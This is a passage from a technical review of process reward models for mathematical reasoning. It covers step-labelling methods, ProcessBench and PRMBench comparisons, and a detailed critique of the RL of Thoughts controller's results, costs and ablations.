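*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction between PRMs and value models that explains both errors. A PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Completions measure this chance, so a PRM trained on them is largely a value model. In the notation of the theory, it estimates V^μ, where μ is the completer.

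A wrong step can score well if the error doesn't affect the final answer. In the geometry problem, one refinement misplaced the centre of the rhombus, but this didn't change the area. All eight endings from that point could therefore give 4.5, and both labels would be 1. An annotator following the instructions of Uesato and colleagues would mark the same step as a major mistake.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Showing students a sound solution requires correct steps. A controller that only has to reach right answers could use an estimate of the chance of success, which is close to the potential recommended in theory. But the estimate measures the completer's chance of success, and the controller depends on its own reasoner's. A strong completer can still reach the right answer after a bad step, and a weak one can fail after a good step. Adding up these estimates across steps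 also counts the same success several times, as explained earlier.

### Judges and cheaper checks

Another language model can also label steps directly, without finishing the solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, to judge each step. What counts as a good step depends on the judge's instructions. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines good steps as correct, easy to verify, suited to the context and sensible in direction. Its judge marks a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, which could penalise the rare hard steps that make progress on a problem possible. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and instead trains a PRM to reproduce its base model's existing ability to judge steps.

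Judge labels and completion labels contain different mistakes, so combining the two methods removes many bad labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues started with 860,000 solutions and kept only the 40% or so where the two methods agreed on the location of the error. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

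Completions also take a lot of computation. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 problems with ten solutions each and eight steps per solution. Sampling eight completions for each of those 800,000 steps requires 6.4 million completions. To reduce this number, the method uses the current PRM to estimate where the error is, choosing the step where the score drops most. If five steps score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.25, the estimate is step 4. The completer then tries to finish the solution from only steps 3 and 4. If it succeeds from step 3 and fails from step 4, the estimate is confirmed. If it succeeds from step 4, the method relabels step 4 as correct, and if it fails from step 3, the method relabels step 3 as incorrect.

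Checking and correcting a PRM's initial labels took a half to a third of the computation and time of checking every step. It also took less computation than a binary search, which tests the middle of the solution and keeps halving the part that contains the error. However, each correction moves the boundary between steps labeled correct and incorrect by only one step, so a guess that is three steps off leaves some labels wrong. Corrections matter because the check rejected the PRM's initial labels for 51% to 78% of solutions, depending on the models and the task.

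Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested the method on models with at most 2 billion parameters. Correcting the step at the guessed position instead of a random step raised a Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 40.9% to 41.6%, and a Llama model's from 31.7% to 34.2%. The saving in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### From labels to a score

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy between the labels y and the PRM's scores r, summed over the K steps of a solution:

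L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], for i from 1 to K.

If a step's label is 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.2 adds 1.61, so confident mistakes add the most. With a soft label of 0.625, the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.625. For soft labels, some developers instead use the squared difference between the score and the label, (r − y)².

Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found the same with unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. When they required more than one success in eight for a positive label, performance fell as the threshold rose. They argue that giving a fully correct step a soft label below 1 blurs the difference between right and wrong.

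Developers rank whole solutions by combining each solution's step scores into one number. The table compares four ways to do this on two invented solutions, one with six fairly good steps and one with a weak step in the middle.

| Rule | Six steps, each 0.90 | Three steps: 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.83 |

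The last score and the product rank the solution with the weak step higher, while the other two rules rank the longer solution higher. Multiplying penalises length because even good steps lower the product. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which estimates the chance that every step is correct, but the minimum gave nearly the same result (77.6%, compared with 78.2% for the product).

How step scores are combined matters more for PRMs trained on completions. If such a PRM outputs 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the estimated chance of success after the last step is 0.9, and the product of 0.38 has no clear meaning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for these PRMs, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or judges. Developers don't always follow this pattern. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for Math-Shepherd's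 PRM, and *ProcessThinker* (2026) uses the mean completion success rate over all steps as a training reward.

### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a model can find mistakes. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from GSM8K to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. The benchmark includes a solution only if three experts agreed, out of at most five consulted. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge.

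The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The first is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first mistake, and the second is the share of correct solutions that it accepts in full. A model that accepts every solution gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its F1 is 0.

The experts also found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Wei and colleagues' result, in which two of 50 traces were right by coincidence, is therefore typical of school problems. If only the final answer is checked, far more bad reasoning is rewarded on hard problems.

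Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare the sources of labels. They also measured how often each PRM picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Right answer picked from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

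The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The general reason, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), is that telling right answers from wrong ones and finding faulty steps are different abilities. A PRM that rejects a right answer with faulty reasoning scores lower on the first test and higher on the second. The first test's ranking is weak evidence, because the three scores span only one percentage point and simple majority voting beat them all with 66.2%. The ProcessBench gap is large, but the human labels cover different solutions from those in the other two rows. Comparing completions with the judge is cleaner because their labels cover the same data.

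Some PRMs behave much like ORMs. Four of the PRMs tested, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the step with the answer often decided the ranking. On ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake 3.8% of the time, and one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time.

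Later work has looked for better automatic labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer, and these labels performed better than completion labels on every part of ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports its best overall result from a PRM trained with extra step annotations, and a very low overall result from automatic pseudo-labels.

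### PRMs that write a critique

Most of these PRMs output only a number. Critique-writing PRMs first explain what is right or wrong with a step, which lets them redo a calculation before judging it. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, an early example from 2025.

A more recent process reward model (PRM), described in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), also reads the steps after the one it judges. It checks whether the step fits what came before, is valid in itself and still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps make good use of it. Including the later steps reduced the share of cases in which a PRM put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped treating useful detours as mistakes.

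*PRMBench* (2025) tests whether a PRM can tell if a step is needed (simplicity) and if it is right (soundness), and whether it detects things like a missing condition (sensitivity). According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model inserted the errors and people checked them. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) notes that PRMBench averages one F1 for flawed solutions and one for correct ones, so its scores aren't on the same scale as ProcessBench's.

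| Model | How it judges | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Score, completion labels | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Score, human labels | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Score, filtered labels | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Score, filtered labels | – | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | Critique | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Critique, sees later steps | 74.6 | 75.8 |
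| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Prompted judge | 68.8 | 87.9 |

GPRM's advantage is clearest on PRMBench. On ProcessBench it leads GenPRM, a model half its size, by 1.5 points and trails the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that was given only a prompt, has the best ProcessBench score. Current general models are far stronger, so a specialised PRM's main advantage is probably that it uses less compute per score, which matters when training needs many thousands of scores.

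PRMs are weak at detecting redundant steps. On PRMBench's test for this, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0 and GPRM-14B scored 69.5, both well below their scores for soundness. This matters for a controller because a PRM that can't recognise a needless step will also reward a needless "refine", which adds to the incentive for longer reasoning that summing scores creates.

### Scoring a debate or a refinement

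A PRM learns from solutions that go directly from question to answer. The output of "refine" or "debate" differs from these solutions in ways that affect the PRM's score.

Refinement often follows a mistake, but most human labelling stops at the mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first negative step, so their PRM's training data had no labelled examples of repairs. Uesato and colleagues treated every step after a mistake as incorrect, even one that fixed it. A PRM that followed those labels perfectly would give a successful refinement a low score.

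Completion labels handle repair better. If refining raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 7/8, the average soft label rises from 0.125 to 0.875. The average hard label rises only from about 0.66 to almost 1, because at least one of eight completions usually succeeds even from the flawed solution. So the labels that are worst at locating errors may be better for a controller that has to learn when to refine. ProcessBench can't show this because it tests only whether the first mistake is found. A judge's instructions can also allow for repair, and *VersaPRM* explicitly counts correcting an earlier mistake as a good step.

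A debate is harder to score because it states several plans, including wrong ones that it goes on to reject. A PRM trained to penalise false statements may therefore mark down a debate that reaches the right conclusion. Length is another problem, since a controller's operations have no standard length and one debate may fill several paragraphs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that models divide their solutions into steps unevenly, so they had another model redraw the boundaries before experts labelled the steps.

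GPRM's use of later steps would help with both operations, since a detour or a rejected plan makes sense once the reader knows what followed. A step-by-step search would have to complete each candidate solution before scoring it. Training a controller is less demanding, because the system could score all the steps together after the episode ends.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It groups errors by reasoning pattern, including decomposition and verification, so it covers steps that resemble operations in a library. But it tests errors in written solutions rather than the text that a "refine" prompt produces, and it has no category for debate. Hao and colleagues offer indirect evidence by showing that Math-Shepherd's scores correlate with correct answers in RL of Thoughts.

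Results on other unfamiliar text are mixed. GPRM, which was trained on maths problems, found the earliest error in 54% of the records of AI agents carrying out tasks, compared with 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents that use tools, found that selecting by outcome first and then by step quality gave better results than using either alone. *PRO-Step* argues that when a model looks up documents, a PRM also has to check each step against the evidence, which PRMs trained on formal reasoning haven't learned to do.

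### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

Two PRMs with identical ProcessBench results can train a controller to prefer opposite routes, because ProcessBench turns each score into a yes or no, while the controller uses the number itself. For PRMs with freely scaled scores, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* sets the threshold where F1 on the MATH subset is highest. Squaring every score and adjusting the threshold to match would leave F1 unchanged but could reverse the controller's preference. In the earlier length calculation, five steps of 0.6 returned more than three steps of 0.8. After squaring, the five steps return 1.47 and the three steps 1.73, so the controller would learn to prefer the shorter route.

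Benchmarks also test a PRM on a fixed set of solutions, whereas training pushes the reasoner toward whatever solutions the PRM scores highly. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates has a similar but milder effect. Wang, Li and colleagues found that as the number of candidates grew, their 70-billion-parameter reward models became more accurate at picking answers, while the 7-billion-parameter ones became less accurate. A larger set of candidates was more likely to include a wrong solution that the small models overrated. When a small reward model scored solutions from a larger generator, the results were worse than majority voting, so the PRM needs to be strong relative to the reasoner.

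Training the solver makes its solutions less like those the PRM was trained on. Before this training, Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a right answer for 37.3% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After Wang, Li and colleagues trained the solver on the PRM's scores, the PRM reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%, so the solver had improved but the PRM no longer beat majority voting. Pan and colleagues note that reward scores sometimes vary a lot between wordings with the same meaning. A controller can't rewrite the reasoner's text, but it can learn which operations produce wording that the PRM overrates, which can lead to the over-optimisation measured in training experiments.

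One partial remedy is a PRM that also predicts how reliable its score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) outputs a mean score μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is more certain. It then subtracts half a standard deviation:

s = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

A step with μ = 0.8 gets a final score of 0.75 if κ = 15 and 0.66 if κ = 1. A controller trained on these scores would get less reward for choosing operations that are hard for the PRM to judge. This would work for debates only if κ is low on the debates that the PRM scores wrongly, which a test on ordinary solution steps can't show.

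## A complete system and its benchmark results

RL of Thoughts, the system behind the geometry example, combines a frozen reasoner, five operations, a process reward model (PRM) for training and a controller with only 2,566 parameters. Hao and colleagues released it in May 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It beat the best of five simpler methods in 31 of 33 tests. The gains are clearest on graduate-level science questions and often tiny on school mathematics. The system probably takes more compute to run than its reported token counts suggest.

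### The seven marks

Before each choice, the reasoner receives the problem, the steps so far and a prompt with the seven questions from the geometry example. It must give one of four marks for each question, with a reason, and must not continue solving. The seven marks, such as 3 2 3 3 3 1 3, reduce a page of algebra to one of 4⁷, or 16,384, possible states.

In the prompt, marks run from 0 to 3, but Hao and colleagues also describe the state as binary, arguing that language models handle a yes-or-no judgement better than a fine scale. A binary state would have only 128 possible values and could not record "unsure" or "does not apply". The prompt is probably the better guide for anyone rebuilding the system, since the reasoner works from that text.

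The marks are fairly accurate. Hao and colleagues checked 100 of the reasoner's self-assessments by hand and agreed with 82. The other 18 matter because the controller has no other information to use. One failed run contains the kind of hidden error described in the discussion of state aliasing. The task was to find p, q and r such that x³ − 3x² + 4x − 1 divides x⁹ + px⁶ + qx³ + r. The reasoner derived 3q = 24p − 36, which is wrong because the solution is p = 6, q = 31 and r = −1, giving 93 on the left and 108 on the right. The reasoner then marked its set-up as correct, and the controller picked Debate when it needed Refine.

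### What each operation runs

Each operation is a prompt or a short chain of prompts, all sent to the same reasoner.

| Operation | Calls to the reasoner | Text added to the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reason one step | Continue by one step | The new step |
| Decompose | List subtasks; carry out each in turn; summarise | The summary |
| Debate | Propose three plans; compare them; take one step of the best plan | The last step |
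| Refine | Check and improve the current step, without going further | The revised step |
| Terminate | Give the final answer in the benchmark's format | The answer |

In Decompose, the first prompt forbids any calculation. Each subtask's prompt includes the results of the earlier subtasks and forbids splitting the task further. Splitting a problem into four subtasks takes six calls. Debate takes three calls and, despite its name, involves only one model, which compares its own plans.

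Discarding the intermediate text makes these operations easier to score. The two plans that a debate rejects aren't passed to the PRM, so they can't lower the debate's score. But with Decompose, the PRM scores a summary of the working, so it can detect a mistake inside a subtask only if the mistake appears in the summary.

Refine is limited in a different way because it leaves the flawed step in place. The published procedure appends every operation's output to the existing text, so the corrected version comes after the flawed step. The library has no operation that erases earlier work, though the theory of imperfect verifiers suggests one would be useful.

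### The rules and the number of sequences

Three rules limit what the controller can do. Once the answer appears in the text, the controller can only choose Terminate. If it chooses Refine first, the system runs Reason one step instead, because there is nothing to refine yet. After five operations, the system runs Terminate automatically.

These rules reduce the number of possible sequences. The controller can terminate at once, which is one sequence. Otherwise it has three distinct openings (Reason one step, Decompose and Debate) and four options at each later step before Terminate. If five operations can precede Terminate, the total is

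1 + 3 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 1,024.

If Terminate has to be one of the five, the total is 256. The 3,000 training episodes are enough to try all 1,024 sequences about three times each, so a controller that only memorised the best one would have little to learn. It is harder to learn which sequence suits which problem.

### The reward and the training problems

The controller's reward is the score from Math-Shepherd's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which is computed without the correct answer. The controller is therefore only as good as these scores, which predict success weakly. On MATH, their correlation with a correct final answer was 0.20 after the first step and 0.24 after the fourth. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several everyday facts, it rose from 0.16 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.24 means that the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in success. The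 controller may still be able to learn from these scores because it averages over thousands of steps.

Hao and colleagues do use correct answers to select the training problems. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct all 7,500 MATH training problems with a plain request for the answer and kept the 1,736 it got wrong. Each episode uses one of these problems, drawn at random.

Training on problems the reasoner has failed focuses the controller on cases where it could help. It also gives the controller a higher share of flawed solutions than it will encounter in a test where the reasoner gets four problems in five right. In the aliasing example, Refine was better than Terminate only when many solutions were flawed, so a controller trained this way could learn to refine too often. One published failure is consistent with this. The reasoner had correctly found that a sum of cosines beginning with cos(2π/7)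 equals −1/2 and had marked the step as correct, but the controller chose Refine anyway, and the reasoner replaced the result with a false identity.

### How the controller learns

The controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an estimate of the return for each operation. Suppose an operation a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′. The network then moves its estimate for a towards a target:

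y = r + γ × Q_target(s′, a\*), where a\* is the operation with the highest Q_online(s′, ·).

Here Q_online is the network being trained, and Q_target is an older copy that the program updates at intervals of 50. After Terminate there is no next state, so the target is just r.

For example, suppose the controller picks Refine, its current estimate for that choice is 2.05, and the PRM gives 0.80. In the next state, the online network ranks Debate highest, and the older copy's estimate for Debate is 1.70. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.80 + 0.9 × 1.70 = 2.33, so the estimate for Refine rises from 2.05 toward 2.33.

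The algorithm's full name is Double-Dueling DQN, and "double" refers to its use of two networks. A single network would tend to overestimate values. If all five operations have a true value of 1.0 and each estimate is slightly off, the highest estimate will usually be above 1.0, and training would carry that error into the value estimates for earlier states. When one network picks the operation and another estimates its value, their errors are less likely to coincide.

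"Dueling" describes the shape of the network. One branch estimates the value of the state, V, and another estimates how much better or worse each operation is, A:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (the mean of A over the five operations).

Any experience in a state then updates V, which improves the estimates for all five operations at once. This is useful in states where the choice of operation hardly matters. When Hao and colleagues trained a version without the two branches, it was a little less stable but reached about the same level.

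The parameter count of 2,566 fits a simple layout in which seven inputs feed 32 units (256 parameters), which feed two branches of 32 units each (1,056 parameters per branch). One branch ends in a single output (33 parameters) and the other in five (165 parameters).

At first the controller picks every operation at random. The chance of a random pick is multiplied by 0.9995 at each step, so it halves after about 1,400 steps and is near 1% after 9,000. The program keeps the latest 500 steps in memory and learns from batches of 64. It uses the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and halves every 1,000 episodes. In a longer run of 5,000 episodes, rewards had almost stopped rising by episode 3,000, when standard training ends.

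With at most five choices per episode, 3,000 episodes provide at most 15,000 choices, fewer than the number of possible states. The controller therefore can't learn the best operation for each state separately, so it has to generalise from similar sets of marks.

### Three runs and a vote

For each test question, the system runs the whole procedure three times without the PRM. The reasoner samples at temperature 1.0, which leaves its token probabilities unchanged. A program then compares the three answers, treating equivalent ones such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and returns the most common. If all three differ, it picks one at random.

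Voting raises accuracy by itself. A model that answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy would reach about 78% by a majority of three, if its errors were independent (3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 0.784). Real errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the true gain is smaller. Comparing RL of Thoughts with a single chain-of-thought trace still attributes this gain to the controller. Self-consistency is a fairer comparison because it also votes.

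### Results on seven benchmarks

Hao and colleagues compared the system with five other methods: asking for the answer directly, chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting without them, self-consistency with four samples, and a tree of thoughts with two layers of five nodes. When a model's developer had published a score, Hao and colleagues used it instead of running their own test, so some baselines may have used different prompts.

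Four of the benchmarks are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH (5,000 test problems), and the competition sets AIME24 and AMC23. The others are StrategyQA, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), and MMLU-STEM (easier science questions, also multiple-choice). Every RL of Thoughts score in the table comes from one controller, trained with Qwen2.5-14B on MATH. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of the best other method, followed by that of RL of Thoughts.

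| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 16.67 → 23.33 | 16.67 → 23.33 | – | 13.33 → 20.00 | 30.00 → 33.33 |
| AMC23 | 62.50 → 65.00 | 55.00 → 60.00 | – | 67.50 → 70.00 | 60.00 → 67.50 |
| MATH | 80.04 → 80.38 | 76.36 → 76.70 | 51.93 → 56.56 | 76.84 → 77.36 | 94.80 → 95.78 |
| GSM8K | 94.80 → 94.16 | 92.12 → 92.87 | 87.04 → 90.07 | 93.93 → 93.86 | 93.21 → 94.47 |
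| GPQA | 45.54 → 51.34 | 38.84 → 44.64 | 33.48 → 46.88 | 46.42 → 54.02 | 50.22 → 56.47 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.71 → 88.93 | 83.25 → 85.06 | 74.72 → 80.56 | 86.55 → 88.23 | 76.68 → 81.26 |
| StrategyQA | 80.06 → 81.22 | 78.45 → 79.04 | 78.89 → 84.42 | 82.53 → 82.68 | 63.75 → 68.56 |

The GPQA results are the strongest evidence for the system. All five reasoners gained at least 5.8 points over the best other method, which was self-consistency every time. Self-consistency also uses a vote, so the vote doesn't explain the difference. The largest gain, with Llama, corresponds to 210 correct answers out of 448 instead of 150. At least for Qwen2.5-7B, the gain wasn't due to one lucky run, since its GPQA score averaged 44.78% over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

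Many of the other gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. With Qwen2.5-14B, the lead on MATH is 17 problems out of 5,000, or 0.34 points, while the standard error of a score on that test is about 0.6 points. GPT-4o-mini's lead on StrategyQA is one question, if the test set has 687 questions, as the percentages suggest. Both losses are on GSM8K, where the reasoners already answer almost everything correctly, so an extra step has more chance to do harm than good.

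AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a score of 23.33% means seven solved, compared with five for the best other method. Self-consistency with the same reasoner solved two, fewer than the five solved by a single chain-of-thought trace, which gives an idea of how much luck affects these scores.

These small sets have a large effect on the averages. With Qwen2.5-14B, RL of Thoughts averages 69.19% over the seven benchmarks and self-consistency 62.94%, a lead of 6.25 points. AIME24 and AMC23, with 70 problems between them, supply 78% of that lead. On the other five benchmarks the average lead is 1.9 points. The conference abstract makes a more careful claim than the first version did: Hao and colleagues now report better results "in most cases" and gains of up to 13.4% "in challenging situations". (The 13.4 is in percentage points. Relative to the baseline, Llama's score on GPQA rose by 40%.)

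The abstract also claims that the controller makes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters comparable to models around ten times larger. The models behind this claim include Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion, and GPT-4o-mini, whose size is known only from outside estimates. The comparison is also uneven because the larger models answered with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, while the smaller ones had up to five operations per run and a vote over three runs.

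All five reasoners are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The DeepSeek model is the closest to a current reasoning model. It writes long free-form traces without any controller, and used nearly 12,000 tokens per AIME problem when asked directly. Adding the controller still raised its score by 6.25 points on GPQA and about one point on MATH. This is some evidence that a controller can improve free-form reasoning, but it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model and may not hold for models that already check and revise their own work well.

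### Moving the controller to other reasoners and tasks

Hao and colleagues trained the controller on MATH with Qwen2.5-14B as the reasoner, so only one of the 33 results in the table is for the combination used in training. The other 32 measure transfer to a different benchmark, a different reasoner, or both. They also trained controllers with two other reasoners and tested every pairing of controller and reasoner on MATH.

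| Controller trained with | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.38 | 56.56 | 77.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.48 | 53.60 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.84 | 56.94 | 78.08 |
| Self-consistency (no controller) | 80.04 | 51.74 | 76.84 |

Every controller beat self-consistency with every reasoner, so the policies do transfer. But no reasoner did best with its own controller. Llama's controller was the worst of the three for Llama and the best for the other two. If the controllers had learned the weaknesses of their own reasoners, the matched pairs should have scored highest. The results seem instead to reflect general habits, such as rechecking a step before moving on, and a good deal of variation between training runs. The 3.3-point gap between the controllers on Llama is about 167 problems, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

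Transfer between tasks used Qwen2.5-14B throughout, with the controller trained on a different benchmark each time.

| Controller trained on | MATH | GPQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.38 | 51.34 | 81.22 |
| GPQA | 80.76 | 53.57 | 80.64 |
| StrategyQA | 79.94 | 50.22 | 81.37 |
| Self-consistency (no controller) | 80.04 | 45.54 | 80.06 |

A matched controller helped on GPQA and StrategyQA, but the StrategyQA controller fell just below self-consistency on MATH. The 53.57% on GPQA needs some caution because the controller seems to have trained on more than half of its test questions. Its training pool was the 255 questions, out of 448, that the reasoner had failed, and the test scores are consistent with a test set of the same 448 questions (53.57% is 240 of 448).

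The effect of the overlap is probably small. A network that receives seven marks can't store the answers to particular questions, and the reward never included the answers. The controller trained on MATH had no such overlap and still answered 230 questions correctly, compared with 204 for self-consistency.

### Search methods and fine-tuning

A controller picks one operation at a time, while a search method tries several continuations and compares them. Hao and colleagues ran six search methods with Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems, GSM8K, GPQA and StrategyQA, repeating each test five times. The strongest, rStar, uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose its steps and averaged 70.80%, compared with 73.54% for RL of Thoughts and 66.40% for direct answers.

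That lead of 2.7 points is well outside the variation between repetitions, but 60% of it comes from GPQA, where RL of Thoughts scored 44.78% and rStar 38.17%. On the MATH problems the two were one point apart, with standard deviations of 1.35 and 1.02. The comparison mostly shows that the unusual GPQA gain remains when the baseline is stronger than simple prompting.

Fine-tuning the reasoner can give higher scores on mathematics. With Llama-3.1-8B, RL of Thoughts scored 56.56% on MATH, while the published score for AceMath, a fine-tuning method aimed at mathematics, was 64.42%. On GSM8K the two were nearly level, at 90.07% and 90.45%. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new reasoner and takes far more computation, so a controller that can be reused with different reasoners remains attractive where fine-tuning is too expensive or isn't available.

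### What the system costs to run

Training the controller takes little compute. An episode used an average of 5,004 input tokens (text the reasoner reads) and 1,448 output tokens (text it writes), so 3,000 episodes use about 15 million input tokens and 4.3 million output tokens, plus the compute for the PRM's scoring. One trained controller can then be used with many reasoners and tasks.

The recurring cost is in answering questions. The table gives the reported tokens per question with Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

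| Method | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 235 | 577 | 812 |
| Self-consistency | 4,884 | 2,169 | 7,053 |
| Tree of thoughts | 5,001 | 6,960 | 11,961 |
| RL of Thoughts | 8,112 | 1,732 | 9,844 |

RL of Thoughts uses many input tokens because every operation and every self-assessment resends the problem and the earlier steps. It uses far fewer output tokens than tree of thoughts, which is an advantage because models generate output one token at a time. Hao and colleagues put its total token use at 78% of tree of thoughts', but their figures for Qwen2.5-14B give 82%. The percentage depends heavily on the reasoning model and is 68% with Qwen2.5-7B and 109% with GPT-4o-mini.

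A bigger doubt is whether these numbers include all three runs the system makes for each question. A training episode is one run, so a test question should use roughly three times as many tokens. On MATH with Qwen2.5-14B, the reported figures are 3,735 input and 1,109 output tokens per question, which is less than one episode. Training problems are harder and need longer solutions, but that hardly explains a fourfold difference. The GSM8K figure is even harder to reconcile with three runs. The reported 634 output tokens would leave 211 per run. A direct answer alone takes 183, and each run must also include written reasons for seven marks at every self-assessment.

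The table therefore probably counts only one of the three runs. If so, the full system with Qwen2.5-14B uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as tree of thoughts, rather than 18% fewer. The same counts appear in the comparison with rStar on GSM8K, GPQA and StrategyQA, where RL of Thoughts averages 2,367 tokens per question and rStar about 3,250. Three runs would bring RL of Thoughts to about 7,100 tokens, more than twice as many as rStar, the search method it is meant to replace.

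## Ablation experiments: which parts do the work

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how the results change. In RL of Thoughts, Hao and colleagues did this for the controller, the reward, the seven marks and the library, nearly always with Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoner. Accuracy fell most when the controller received random marks or was replaced by a simpler rule. Changing the reward or the library made less difference. However, chain-of-thought prompting with a vote, which needs no controller, did better than most of the altered systems.

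### Other ways to choose the next operation

Most of the ablations use three test sets: GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), GPQA (448 science questions) and StrategyQA (687 yes-or-no questions). The averages give each set equal weight, so one GPQA question counts about as much as three GSM8K problems.

| Rule for choosing | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 91.58 | 31.25 | 68.85 | 63.89 |
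| Refine every time | 87.72 | 32.37 | 72.34 | 64.14 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 88.32 | 34.15 | 70.01 | 64.16 |
| Debate every time | 89.99 | 33.04 | 72.05 | 65.03 |
| Decompose, Reason, Refine | 88.38 | 36.16 | 71.13 | 65.22 |
| Supervised controller | 89.84 | 36.83 | 70.31 | 65.66 |
| Prompted language model | 89.16 | 37.95 | 74.38 | 67.16 |
| Trained controller | 92.87 | 44.64 | 79.04 | 72.18 |

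When Hao and colleagues ran the full system five times, the standard deviation was about 0.7 points on each set. If the variation on the three sets is independent, the average scores of two single runs of the same system would typically differ by about half a point. The trained controller's 5-point lead over the prompted model is far larger than that, but the differences between Debate every time, the fixed sequence and the supervised controller are not much larger.

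On GSM8K, every substitute did worse than direct answering. The fixed sequence got about 42 fewer problems right than direct answering did, while the trained controller got 17 more. Extra steps again lowered accuracy on easy problems, and part of what the controller learned may be not to add them there.

The fixed sequence is a weak baseline, though, because Hao and colleagues picked it by analogy with human thinking, and the library allows hundreds of others. The trained controller often produced the sequence Reason, Refine, Debate on MATH, GPQA and StrategyQA. Running that sequence on every question would better test whether the sequence has to adapt to the problem.

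The supervised controller was trained on 20,000 randomly chosen operations to predict each operation's score, and it picks the operation with the highest prediction. It had more data than the reinforcement learning controller, which made at most 15,000 choices in training, but scored 6.5 points lower. Hao and colleagues attribute the gap to the random choices, since reinforcement learning can return to promising routes and collect more data there. Another possible reason is that the supervised controller considers only the next score, so it can't choose a low-scoring step that leads to a better one. Training the reinforcement learning controller with γ = 0 would give it the same limitation and separate the two explanations.

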